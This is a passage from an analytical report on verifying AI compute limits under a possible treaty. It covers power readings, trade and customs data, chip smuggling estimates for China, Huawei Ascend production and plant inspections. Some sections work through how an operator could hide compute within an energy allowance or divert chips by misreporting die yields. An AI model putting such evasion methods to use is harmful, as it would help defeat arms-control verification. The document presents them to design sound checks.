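| Omaha | 126,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | 7.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |

Miotti and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁷ FLOP, as would Aguirre. Both sites could exceed that limit at full utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, but neither would at 40%. An inspector with an accurate power reading could therefore conclude either that a violation was possible or that it wasn't, depending on the assumed utilization. At Omaha's projected 2028 density, even 40% utilization would give 2.1 × 10²⁷ operations.

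An inspector who can't identify the chips has to assume the most efficient ones the state could have obtained. For a Chinese site, that might mean using the density of a site with foreign chips instead of Horinger's. The ceiling would be higher than necessary if the chips were Ascends, but an inspector who wrongly assumed Ascends could miss a violation.

The uncertainties multiply because the formulas multiply and divide the quantities. The next table uses plausible ranges to show the effect.

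| Quantity | Range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Metered IT power | 1% either way | 1.02 |
| Server and IT overhead | 1.5 to 2.0 | 1.33 |
| Chip type | Horinger's or Omaha's | 1.76 |
| Number format | 16-bit or 8-bit | 2 |
| Utilization | 30% to 50% | 1.67 |

Together, these ranges mean the highest estimate can be about 8 times the lowest. With a satellite estimate of power that could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, that ratio would be about 15, so a nearly perfect meter only halves it. Random errors would partly cancel, but an inspector can't count on that when the operator chooses the chips, format and software.

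A power reading is more useful for ruling out large runs at small sites. At Omaha's present density, a site would need at least 0.8 MW to perform 10²⁵ 8-bit operations in 90 days, even at full utilization. An inspector who had checked for other power supplies could rule out such a run at a site that never used more than 0.5 MW. At the projected 2028 density, 0.3 MW would be enough for the run, so the inspector would have to keep updating the power threshold as chips improved.

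### How much computing a known energy total can hide

Knowing the chip type does not fully solve the problem, because the energy used by one operation can vary on the same chip. It depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where it stores them, and its voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much extra work an operator could run without exceeding the energy that the declared work might plausibly need. In simplified form:

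hidden operations ≤ unexplained energy allowance / lowest energy per hidden operation

The allowance is the difference between the most and least energy that the declared work and overheads could need. Suppose the declared work should use between 0.9 and 1.1 gigawatt-hours. An operator who completed it with 0.9 could use another 0.2 for hidden work without exceeding the expected maximum. If each hidden operation used half as much energy as a declared one, that 0.2 gigawatt-hours could power twice as many hidden operations as declared ones. The chips would also need enough spare time to run the hidden work.

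Kimpson and colleagues measured these ranges on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, their formula could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. It is a cautious upper limit and may not be achievable, but a workload they designed to match the expected energy hid at least 41%.

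Inspectors with more access could learn the chips' operating conditions and repeat the declared work under them. They could then estimate far more accurately how much energy the work should use. Under the tightest restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%. If the same percentage applied to a cluster of 10,000 H100s, the operator could still hide about 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, more than four times the amount at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit a training run.

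## Customs, trade and sales records as evidence of chip counts

A power reading gives a chip count only if the inspector knows which chips are drawing the power. Trade and sales records can help establish both the chip model and the number of chips, because a few companies sell most accelerators and most of these cross a border before they are installed. TSMC makes and packages most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The records are less useful when a buyer secretly resells the chips or a country makes its own.

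### Tariff codes, value and weight

Customs officers classify goods with the Harmonized System, a list of six-digit codes that nearly all countries use. Code 8542.31 covers processors and controllers, 8471.80 covers certain computer units, including many servers, and 8473.30 covers computer parts such as circuit boards. Many countries publish the value and weight of the goods they trade under each code, broken down by partner country. An analyst can turn the value into a rough chip count:

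number of chips = declared value × share that is AI hardware / value per chip

The share of accelerators in the trade recorded under a customs code is usually unknown. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) gives world imports in 2023 as $304 billion for the processor code and $35 billion for code 8471.80. The processor code also covers the processors in phones, cars and laptops, and World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* warns that codes this broad can't separate accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. At $25,000 each, there would be about 600,000 accelerators if they made up 5% of the processor trade, and 1.8 million if they made up 15%.

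Trade figures for a single route can narrow the range. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. AI servers are the most likely reason for the sudden increase.

The price per chip is also uncertain. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a report that the Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) includes a case of 10,000 H100s worth $250 million, or $25,000 each. At these prices, Taiwan's March exports to Malaysia contained between 55,000 and 75,000 chips if they were all AI servers. If $402 million of those exports were ordinary computers, the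 lower figure falls to about 43,000.

Value per kilogram can help distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so at $25,000 per chip it is worth at least $1,500 per kilogram. A $10,000 ordinary server weighing 25 kilograms is worth $400 per kilogram. If a shipment of only these two types averaged $1,000 per kilogram, AI servers would make up about half its weight and four-fifths of its value. But some ordinary servers contain a lot of expensive memory, and traders don't always declare the weight.

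Records of individual shipments can be more specific because some name the chip. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), from the American nonprofit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips reach China. According to Tom's Hardware, C4ADS found $13.4 million of Nvidia GPUs that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. Some of the most valuable shipments had no declared weight or freight cost, and their prices were suspiciously round numbers.

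At $25,000 each, $13.4 million would buy only about 540 chips. C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chip, so the true number could be far higher. These records are useful for identifying routes and companies but poor for estimating a country's total chip count.

### Mirror statistics and re-exports

A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear in both countries' records, so comparing one country's exports with its partner's imports, a method called mirror statistics, can reveal goods that only one side recorded. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference consisted entirely of AI servers, it would amount to roughly 95,000 to 130,000 chips.

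Some difference is normal because import values usually include freight and insurance and export values don't, but that can't explain a sixfold gap. Re-exports could explain more of it, because countries generally record imports by where the goods were made and exports by their last known destination. If a Malaysian manufacturer sold a server to a Hong Kong trader without knowing that the trader would send it on to China, Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong, while China would record an import from Malaysia. The gap is therefore consistent with smuggling, as Juniewicz puts it, but doesn't prove it.

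The comparison worked partly because the importers had little reason to hide their imports. According to Epoch AI, selling chips that the United States restricts isn't illegal in China. If a treaty limited China's own chips, the Chinese government might have a reason to leave imports out of its statistics. Verifiers would then depend on the exporting country's records, which were incomplete in this case.

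Re-exports can also make analysts count the same chip more than once. If a chip goes from Taiwan to Vietnam for testing, back to Taiwan, and then to Malaysia in a server, adding up all exports counts it three times. Analysts can subtract each country's re-exports from its imports, but only if someone declared those re-exports. If Malaysia imported 100,000 chips and traders secretly sent 30,000 on to China, Malaysia's apparent stock would be 30,000 too high and China's 30,000 too low.

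### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Three groups have published estimates of chip smuggling into China. The table lists their medians and 90% intervals, the form Epoch AI uses to compare them.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
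| ChinaTalk | Total through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Total through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI's total would be about a third of the AI compute in China. It combines two calculations, one based on chips leaving legal supply chains and the other on chips for sale in China.

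The first method starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted. Epoch AI reduces this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then increases it to account for undetected smuggling. The result depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of 188,000, and a rate of 10% would imply 1.5 million. Epoch AI's median assumption is 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, though chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect than those crimes. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

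The second calculation multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by their average sales. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that buyers imported without these sellers. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the top of the interval is 2.3 million.

Some evidence for the market comes from advertisements. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate, or several may advertise the same chips.

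The three groups' similar results are weaker evidence than they seem, because Epoch AI modeled its resale calculation on CNAS's work and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used CNAS's figure for 2024. A single new case can also change an estimate considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents when US prosecutors charged people at the server maker Supermicro over the alleged diversion of about $2.5 billion of chips.

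The Megaspeed case shows how hard it is to establish whether chips are missing. Grunewald describes an audit in late 2025 in which Nvidia found about 86,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but two of the eight data center operators it claimed to have visited said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's list of cases includes the 50,000 chips the audit didn't find, counted as 111,000 H100-equivalents. Without them, its total of alleged diversions would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100-equivalents.

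Electricity use can sometimes help resolve such disputes. A Bangkok company reportedly received $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case. Grunewald writes that these would need more than 100 MW of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred MW. That makes it doubtful that the servers stayed in Thailand, though it doesn't show where they went.

Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, attributes to Epoch AI an estimate that about two million chips entered China through concealed routes in 2024 and 2025. That is nearly twice the top of the interval in Epoch AI's April report, so the April figures are safer to use.

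### Counting chips from company revenue

Analysts can also estimate chip counts by dividing a maker's revenue from a chip by the chip's average price. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* does this using earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. The method works best when a company sells one model to one market. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export rules for China, and Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth. ChinaTalk puts the count at about 1.5 million chips, which implies a plausible price of about $12,000 each.

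ChinaTalk estimates that China has legally bought foreign chips equal to about 460,000 H100s, with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. The top of that interval is 1.4 times the bottom, whereas ChinaTalk's highest figure for smuggled chips is seven times its lowest.

Revenue is less helpful when a company makes chips for its own use. Amazon rents out computing power from its Trainium accelerators, so there may be no chip sale to count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* therefore starts with two data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic, which it estimates had 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. It assumes these were perhaps half of all Trainium2 chips, for a total of 2.6 million. The total would be 2.2 million if the share were 60%, or 3.3 million if it were 40%. Because the total is calculated from the estimate for the two data centers, it can't serve as an independent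 check on that estimate.

### What the untraced chips leave room for

Sales records can also help identify who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Koopmanschap and Barten used the same project's data to find that 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips have a known owner.

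Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.12 million are in a general category for China, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to stay untraced, and they treat that number as a rough limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

They describe these figures as chips, but the unit is probably H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk quotes Epoch AI's world total as 20 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI implies a similar total when it says that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 3% of the world's compute. The distinction matters to an inspector looking for physical chips, because at the conversion rates ChinaTalk uses, a million H100-equivalents could be 400,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 3 million of Huawei's Ascend 910Bs.

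A million is also not a secure upper limit. If the estimate of the world total were 5% too low, that alone would add another million. Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips extends to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and sales records may list some of those chips under the intermediaries who bought them.

Ownership records also don't show where chips are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not how they are used. A company known to own 500,000 chips could move 20,000 of them to an undeclared building without changing the ownership data, and a government could ask several companies to do this. The remainder therefore limits how many chips unknown owners could hide, but a state could hide more with the help of known owners.

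### Export licenses as a source of chip counts

An export license can identify the chip, the buyer and the permitted quantity, which no tariff code does. For example, the Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) reports that the United States now allows sales of Nvidia's H200 to China and takes 25% of the proceeds. It says that US conditions have made approval difficult and that Beijing is reportedly reluctant to buy. Fernholz describes the payment as a tariff, which the United States can collect because the chips take an indirect route to China. That route could make chips bound for China appear in US import statistics as well.

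Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the United States first allowed their sale there in December 2025. A license limits how many chips can be sold but doesn't prove that they were delivered, so inspectors would still need shipping records and a way to find the chips later.

The US rule on remote access that took effect in November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Suppliers need a license if they know that covered chips will go to a data center, or a group of linked ones, that provides more than this amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The 12 million figure comes from lawyers' summaries of the rule, including Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and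 Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), explains the rule's purpose but doesn't give the figure. The government is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 16,000:

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives a similar conversion for an earlier US rule, equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s. At that rate, 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. In 90 days at 40% utilization, 750 H100s would perform 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the amount at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit a training run. The US government therefore already uses a threshold far below the size of data center that satellites can reliably find.

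Under the Commerce Department's export rule for advanced AI chips, exporters are expected to keep records of how data centers check who owns their customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

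These reports could become a much better record of chip movements than customs statistics. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia also plans to make data centers disclose their GPU imports and power use. But the American reports go to the US government, so China could use them to check US compliance only if a treaty required the US to share them.

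### China's domestic share

Chinese accelerators installed in China never pass through customs as finished chips, so outsiders can learn less from chip imports as the domestic share of China's supply grows.

Estimates of that share for single years are rough. For 2024, Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* compares about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs with roughly one million Nvidia GPUs legally delivered to China, which would put Huawei's share of the chips at 17%. If all the Nvidia chips were H20s, Huawei's share of the compute would be about 31%, because a 910B counts as about a third of an H100-equivalent and an H20 as 15%.

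The table adds ChinaTalk's estimates of smuggling. The domestic figure for 2025 is ChinaTalk's running total of 904,000 H100-equivalents minus the 910Bs made in 2024. The legal figure comes from its totals in the same way.

| H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 67,000 or more | 837,000 or less |
| Legal imports | 150,000 | 95,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 140,000 | 312,000 |
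| Domestic share | 19% or more | 67% or less |
| Legal imports as share of total | 42% or less | 8% or more |

The domestic figure for 2024 is too low because it leaves out every Chinese designer except Huawei. If another 150,000 H100-equivalents belonged in 2024 instead of 2025, the domestic share would be 43% in 2024 and 63% in 2025. Smuggling adds more uncertainty. The domestic share in 2025 could be anywhere from 56% to 76%, based on the ends of ChinaTalk's interval for that year. But the domestic share fairly clearly rose. An outsider with perfect records of legal imports would have seen only about a tenth of the compute that China added in 2025.

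There is no comparable total for 2026. Grunewald's estimate of 40,000 H200s suggests that legal imports of Nvidia chips remained small. ChinaTalk's median estimates imply that, among all the accelerators China had acquired by early 2026, domestic chips provided about half the compute located in the country, legal imports a quarter and smuggled chips a quarter.

Company accounts can partly replace customs data. ChinaTalk used them to estimate China's domestic supply, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million H100-equivalents. It expects more detail as Chinese chip designers prepare to go public. The companies' figures would be harder to trust under a treaty, because they would be reporting on their own government's compliance. An independent estimate would have to start from the output of Huawei's suppliers.

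Chip counts are easier to check against customs records in the United States than in China, as long as American companies buy most of their accelerators from Taiwan. Taiwan's export records would cover much of the American stock but very little of China's new supply, so an agreement that relied on customs data would reveal much more about the United States than about China.

### What still crosses China's borders

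A country that makes its own accelerators may still import the machines and materials to make them. These imports can limit its factories' capacity to produce chips.

| Import | Tariff code | What it helps estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | 8486.20 | Wafers a plant could process | Older machines keep working for years |
| Spare parts for them | 8486.90 | How long the machines can keep running | Plants can stockpile parts |
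| Silicon wafers | 3818.00 | Wafers available for all chips | Most become ordinary chips |
| Light-sensitive chemicals | 3707 | Activity at chip plants | Includes other photographic chemicals |
| Memory chips | 8542.32 | Accelerators that could have HBM | Includes ordinary memory |
| Foreign-made logic dies | 8542.31 | Accelerators made with foreign dies | Includes ordinary processors |

Suppliers' records would be more precise than these codes, and few companies supply the most advanced goods. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and that three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, produce HBM. If each accelerator needed eight HBM stacks, a million imported stacks would supply at most 125,000 accelerators. China could exceed that number only by using stockpiled, smuggled or domestic memory.

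US controls on these goods also generate records. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the rules on chipmaking equipment and added HBM. The rules can apply to equipment made entirely outside the United States if it contains an American chip, and Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that sellers must presume all such equipment contains one. License applications could therefore help show what Chinese plants are trying to buy, even from sellers outside the United States. They won't include machines that the plants bought before the controls or from Chinese manufacturers.

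Foreign-made dies are harder to recognise. A die for a Chinese accelerator can have the same tariff code as a laptop processor, and a front company can order it from a foreign plant. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) addressed this with rules for chip plants and the companies that package and test chips. According to Morrison Foerster, these companies must presume that certain advanced logic chips are restricted data center chips unless they can show otherwise or an approved or authorized company designed the chips. The November 2026 rule narrows the ways to overcome that presumption. A plant that follows the rules has to know whose design it is making chips for, so its order files could reveal dies that customs data would miss.

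## Checking die area and memory at chip and memory plants

To measure the dies and memory of an installed accelerator, an inspector has to take apart working hardware worth tens of thousands of dollars. The plants that make these parts already count their wafers and test every die, because their profits depend on how many dies work. There are also far fewer plants than data centers. Inspectors can therefore check die area and memory most easily during production, and take apart a few finished chips to confirm the design.

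### From wafers to accelerators

Chip plants measure their activity in wafer starts, the number of blank wafers that enter production. An inspector can convert these into finished accelerators:

accelerators = wafer starts × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield / logic dies per accelerator

Die yield is the share of dies that work, and packaging yield is the share of packages that work after assembly. For a 300-millimetre wafer and a die area of *A* square millimetres:

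dies per wafer ≈ π × 150² / A − π × 300 / √(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Epoch AI puts each logic die in Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 665 mm², so about 80 fit on a wafer. The newer Ascend 950 has dies of about 400 mm², so about 143 fit.

Larger dies also fail more often, because each is more likely to contain a defect. If *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre:

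die yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² smartphone die with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, the yield would be 12% for an 800 mm² die, 18% for a 910C die and 35% for a 950 die. One wafer would produce about 14 working 910C dies or 50 working 950 dies. The 50 dies would have about twice the total working area of the 14, which Epoch AI thinks is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies. Actual yields can be higher than calculated, because manufacturers can sell some flawed dies with the damaged cores switched off.

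Memory sets a separate limit:

accelerators = HBM stacks × packaging yield / stacks per accelerator

A 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte memory stacks. A manufacturer can't finish more accelerators than its dies allow or than its memory stacks allow, whichever number is lower.

### How uncertain inputs widen the estimate

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes logic dies for Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of these wafers are for Ascend chips. Epoch AI cites reports that SMIC's yield is below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. The table uses plausible ranges for the number of Ascend wafers and for SMIC's yield, along with Epoch AI's assumed packaging yield of 80%.

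| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts per month | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Dies per year, at 80 per wafer | 4.8 million | 9.6 million | 14.4 million |
| Die yield | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Working dies per year | 0.96 million | 3.4 million | 7.2 million |
| Finished 910Cs per year | 384,000 | 1.3 million | 2.9 million |

The highest result is 7.5 times the lowest. Even an inspector who knew that the plant started exactly 10,000 wafers a month, but didn't know the yield, could estimate anywhere from 768,000 to 1.9 million accelerators.

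The formula can also catch mistakes. Patel and colleagues write that making millions of Ascend dies a month would take at most 20,000 wafers. But 20,000 wafers yield only 1.6 million dies of 665 mm², even if every die works.

Timing also matters, especially when production is growing. Epoch AI assumes that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator. It expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. If the increase were steady, only about 86,000 of the wafers started in 2026 would be in finished accelerators by December, whereas a full year of starts at 30,000 a month would be 360,000 wafers. Epoch AI says allowing for the gradual increase and the delay cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

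### What outsiders can see

Satellite images can show a chip plant being built, and the size of its power supply roughly indicates how much equipment it could run. Deliveries of chipmaking machines are a better guide to capacity. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei's network of plants spent $7.3 billion on such equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could estimate a plant's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. Suppose each machine can make 150,000 exposures a month and each wafer needs 30. Ten machines could then process at most 50,000 wafers a month.

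This limit can be far above actual production of AI chips, because the same machines make smartphone processors. Patel and colleagues calculate that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. They estimate that making over a million would take only a single-digit percentage of that capacity. A plant could therefore greatly change the supply of accelerators by switching what it makes, without any new building or machine.

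### What inspectors could check inside

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical set of checks for advanced chip plants. Companies would report their AI chips and chipmaking machines. Inspectors would look for undeclared machines and signs of tampering or diversion, and monitor everything that passed through the gates.

Production records would allow inspectors to compare what goes into a plant with what comes out:

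wafers received = wafers in stock + wafers in production + wafers shipped + wafers scrapped

Inspectors could check the number of wafers a plant receives against the supplier's records and use cameras to follow wafers between production and storage. The same accounting works for dies and memory stacks, as long as it includes parts that fail.

An obvious way to cheat is to report working dies as failed. Suppose a plant starts 10,000 wafers a month with 80 dies each. If its true yield is 40% but it reports 35%, it can divert 40,000 working dies a month. After packaging losses, these would make 16,000 Ascend 910C chips a month, or 192,000 a year.

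Inspectors could prevent this by counting the failed dies before the plant destroys them. The plant might replace the missing 40,000 dies with blank pieces of silicon, but the blanks would make up about 8% of the reported failures, so a random sample of 40 would have a 96% chance of including at least one.

Checking only at the gate would be less reliable. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors to weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles leaving certain missile plants. But they only had to examine vehicles large enough to carry a missile, whereas those 40,000 dies contain about 20 litres of silicon and could fit in a few suitcases. Scher and colleagues also point out that it is hard to tell what a chip does from the outside. Their draft treaty would start monitoring at the plants that make logic dies and HBM, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly.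 Where monitoring wasn't feasible, AI chip production would have to stop.

Memory plants need similar checks because HBM and ordinary memory begin as similar wafers. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to reach 300,000 memory wafers a month by the end of 2025. Moving another 10% of those wafers to HBM would add 30,000 a month to HBM production, as many as Epoch AI expects CXMT to use for HBM by the end of 2026. CXMT would need more equipment to do this, so inspectors should check the whole plant for it, as well as watching the declared HBM line.

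### Opening a sample chip

An X-ray can show how many dies a package contains and where they are. To measure them accurately, a laboratory removes the lid and packaging material and photographs the bare silicon. It can also cut through a memory stack and count the layers:

memory = stacks × memory layers per stack × capacity per layer

A 910C with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each with eight 2-gigabyte layers, has 128 gigabytes of memory. Counting the blocks visible from above would be less reliable. According to Tom's Hardware, the original Ascend 910 has four HBM stacks and two dummy dies, so an analyst might mistake it for a chip with six stacks.

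One confirmed sample establishes the die area of every genuine unit of that type, because the plant prints them all with the same masks, which are the templates for the circuits. A different die size would need new masks. If inspectors counted 500,000 genuine 910Cs, each with two 665 mm² dies and 128 GB of memory, they could calculate a total of 665 square metres of logic silicon and 64,000 terabytes of memory.

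"Type" has to mean a specific version, though. Huawei's 950PR and 950DT share a logic die but have different memory, and the 950DT comes with either 96 or 144 gigabytes. Epoch AI infers that the 96-gigabyte version has shorter memory stacks. Disabling one of the 144-gigabyte version's four stacks would leave 108 gigabytes. Inspectors would need a sample of each version, chosen at random from the production line so that the manufacturer couldn't prepare a special one.

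A teardown can also reveal who made the parts. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights opened several 910Cs and found logic dies from TSMC and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. But the supplier can vary between units of the same chip. If half of all 910Cs had SMIC dies, three random samples would have a one-in-eight chance of containing only TSMC dies. Establishing each supplier's share takes many samples or production records.

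### Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025

Huawei is a useful test case for how well this accounting works without inspectors. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire collected several estimates for 2025 and chose his own middle and high scenarios. The table adds estimates from Patel and colleagues and from Epoch AI.

| Source | 2025 output | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | AI chips made by China |
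| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | Planned production |
| McGuire, middle scenario | 400,000 | Ascend 910Cs |
| McGuire, high scenario | 800,000 | Ascend 910Cs |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | All Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | All Ascends |

The highest estimate is four times the lowest, perhaps partly because the sources count different things. A figure for chips "made by China" could leave out accelerators that Huawei assembled with foreign dies, while Patel and colleagues include them. Counting dies instead of packages would also double the 910C count.

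McGuire attributes another estimate to the research firm SemiAnalysis, of up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips because of a memory shortage. This doesn't match the firm's September 2025 report by Patel and colleagues, which gives 805,000 for 2025 and forecasts enough Chinese HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 in 2026. McGuire may have used an earlier estimate or confused the years. Either way, the lower figure isn't good evidence against the 805,000.

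The agreement between Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI uses several of SemiAnalysis's figures for wafers and memory.

Huawei's own statements allow a rough check. According to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026), the company said in September 2026 that customers had deployed over 1,000 of its 910C "super-nodes". If each had 384 of the chips, like Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, that would be over 384,000 chips in total. This fits the higher estimates for 2025, but it could also fit the lower ones if Huawei made many of the chips in 2026.

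### The dies from TSMC

Much of the uncertainty about Chinese production comes from dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC despite US export controls. TSMC officially made them for the Chinese firm Sophgo, but reverse engineering showed they matched Huawei's 910B. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and says it followed the rules.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million of these dies. SemiAnalysis calculated that they were enough for 800,000 910Bs, which use one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two. This calculation doesn't allow for packaging losses. If the packaging yield were 80%, the figure Epoch AI uses, the total would fall from 1.85 million accelerators to 1.48 million.

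The TSMC dies could have supplied every Ascend that Patel and colleagues think Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Those shipments would have needed at most about 2.8 million dies, including packaging losses. Patel and colleagues believe SMIC also supplied some, while McGuire suggests it may have made few or none. A correct count of finished Ascends therefore wouldn't show how many dies China could make itself.

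At TSMC's reported yield, these 2.9 million dies would take only about 40,000 wafers, fewer than SMIC could process in a month by the end of 2025. Inspectors in China would not have seen the dies being made. Occasional visits to TSMC might have missed them too, unless someone checked whose design the plant was printing.

### HBM as a second check

Memory can limit output even when a manufacturer has plenty of dies. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but thought Huawei would lack the HBM to finish them all. An inspector would need to track the unused dies, because Huawei could quickly turn them into accelerators if more memory arrived.

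Huawei relied on a stockpile of foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues estimate that China had acquired 13 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement and enforcement of US controls in December 2024. Those 7 million were enough for 875,000 910C chips, before packaging losses. A treaty that gave manufacturers similar notice could encourage similar stockpiling, so inspectors would need to count existing stocks as well as new production.

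Epoch AI's 2026 analysis estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends during the year, based on the memory available for each version.

| Version | Units in 2026 | Memory source |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM from CXMT and a smaller maker, XMC |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

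Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's figure for these chips is close to the 250,000 to 300,000 that Patel and colleagues predicted, although they assumed a different version. Epoch AI's total is five times as large as theirs, mainly because it also includes chips that use foreign HBM or another kind of memory.

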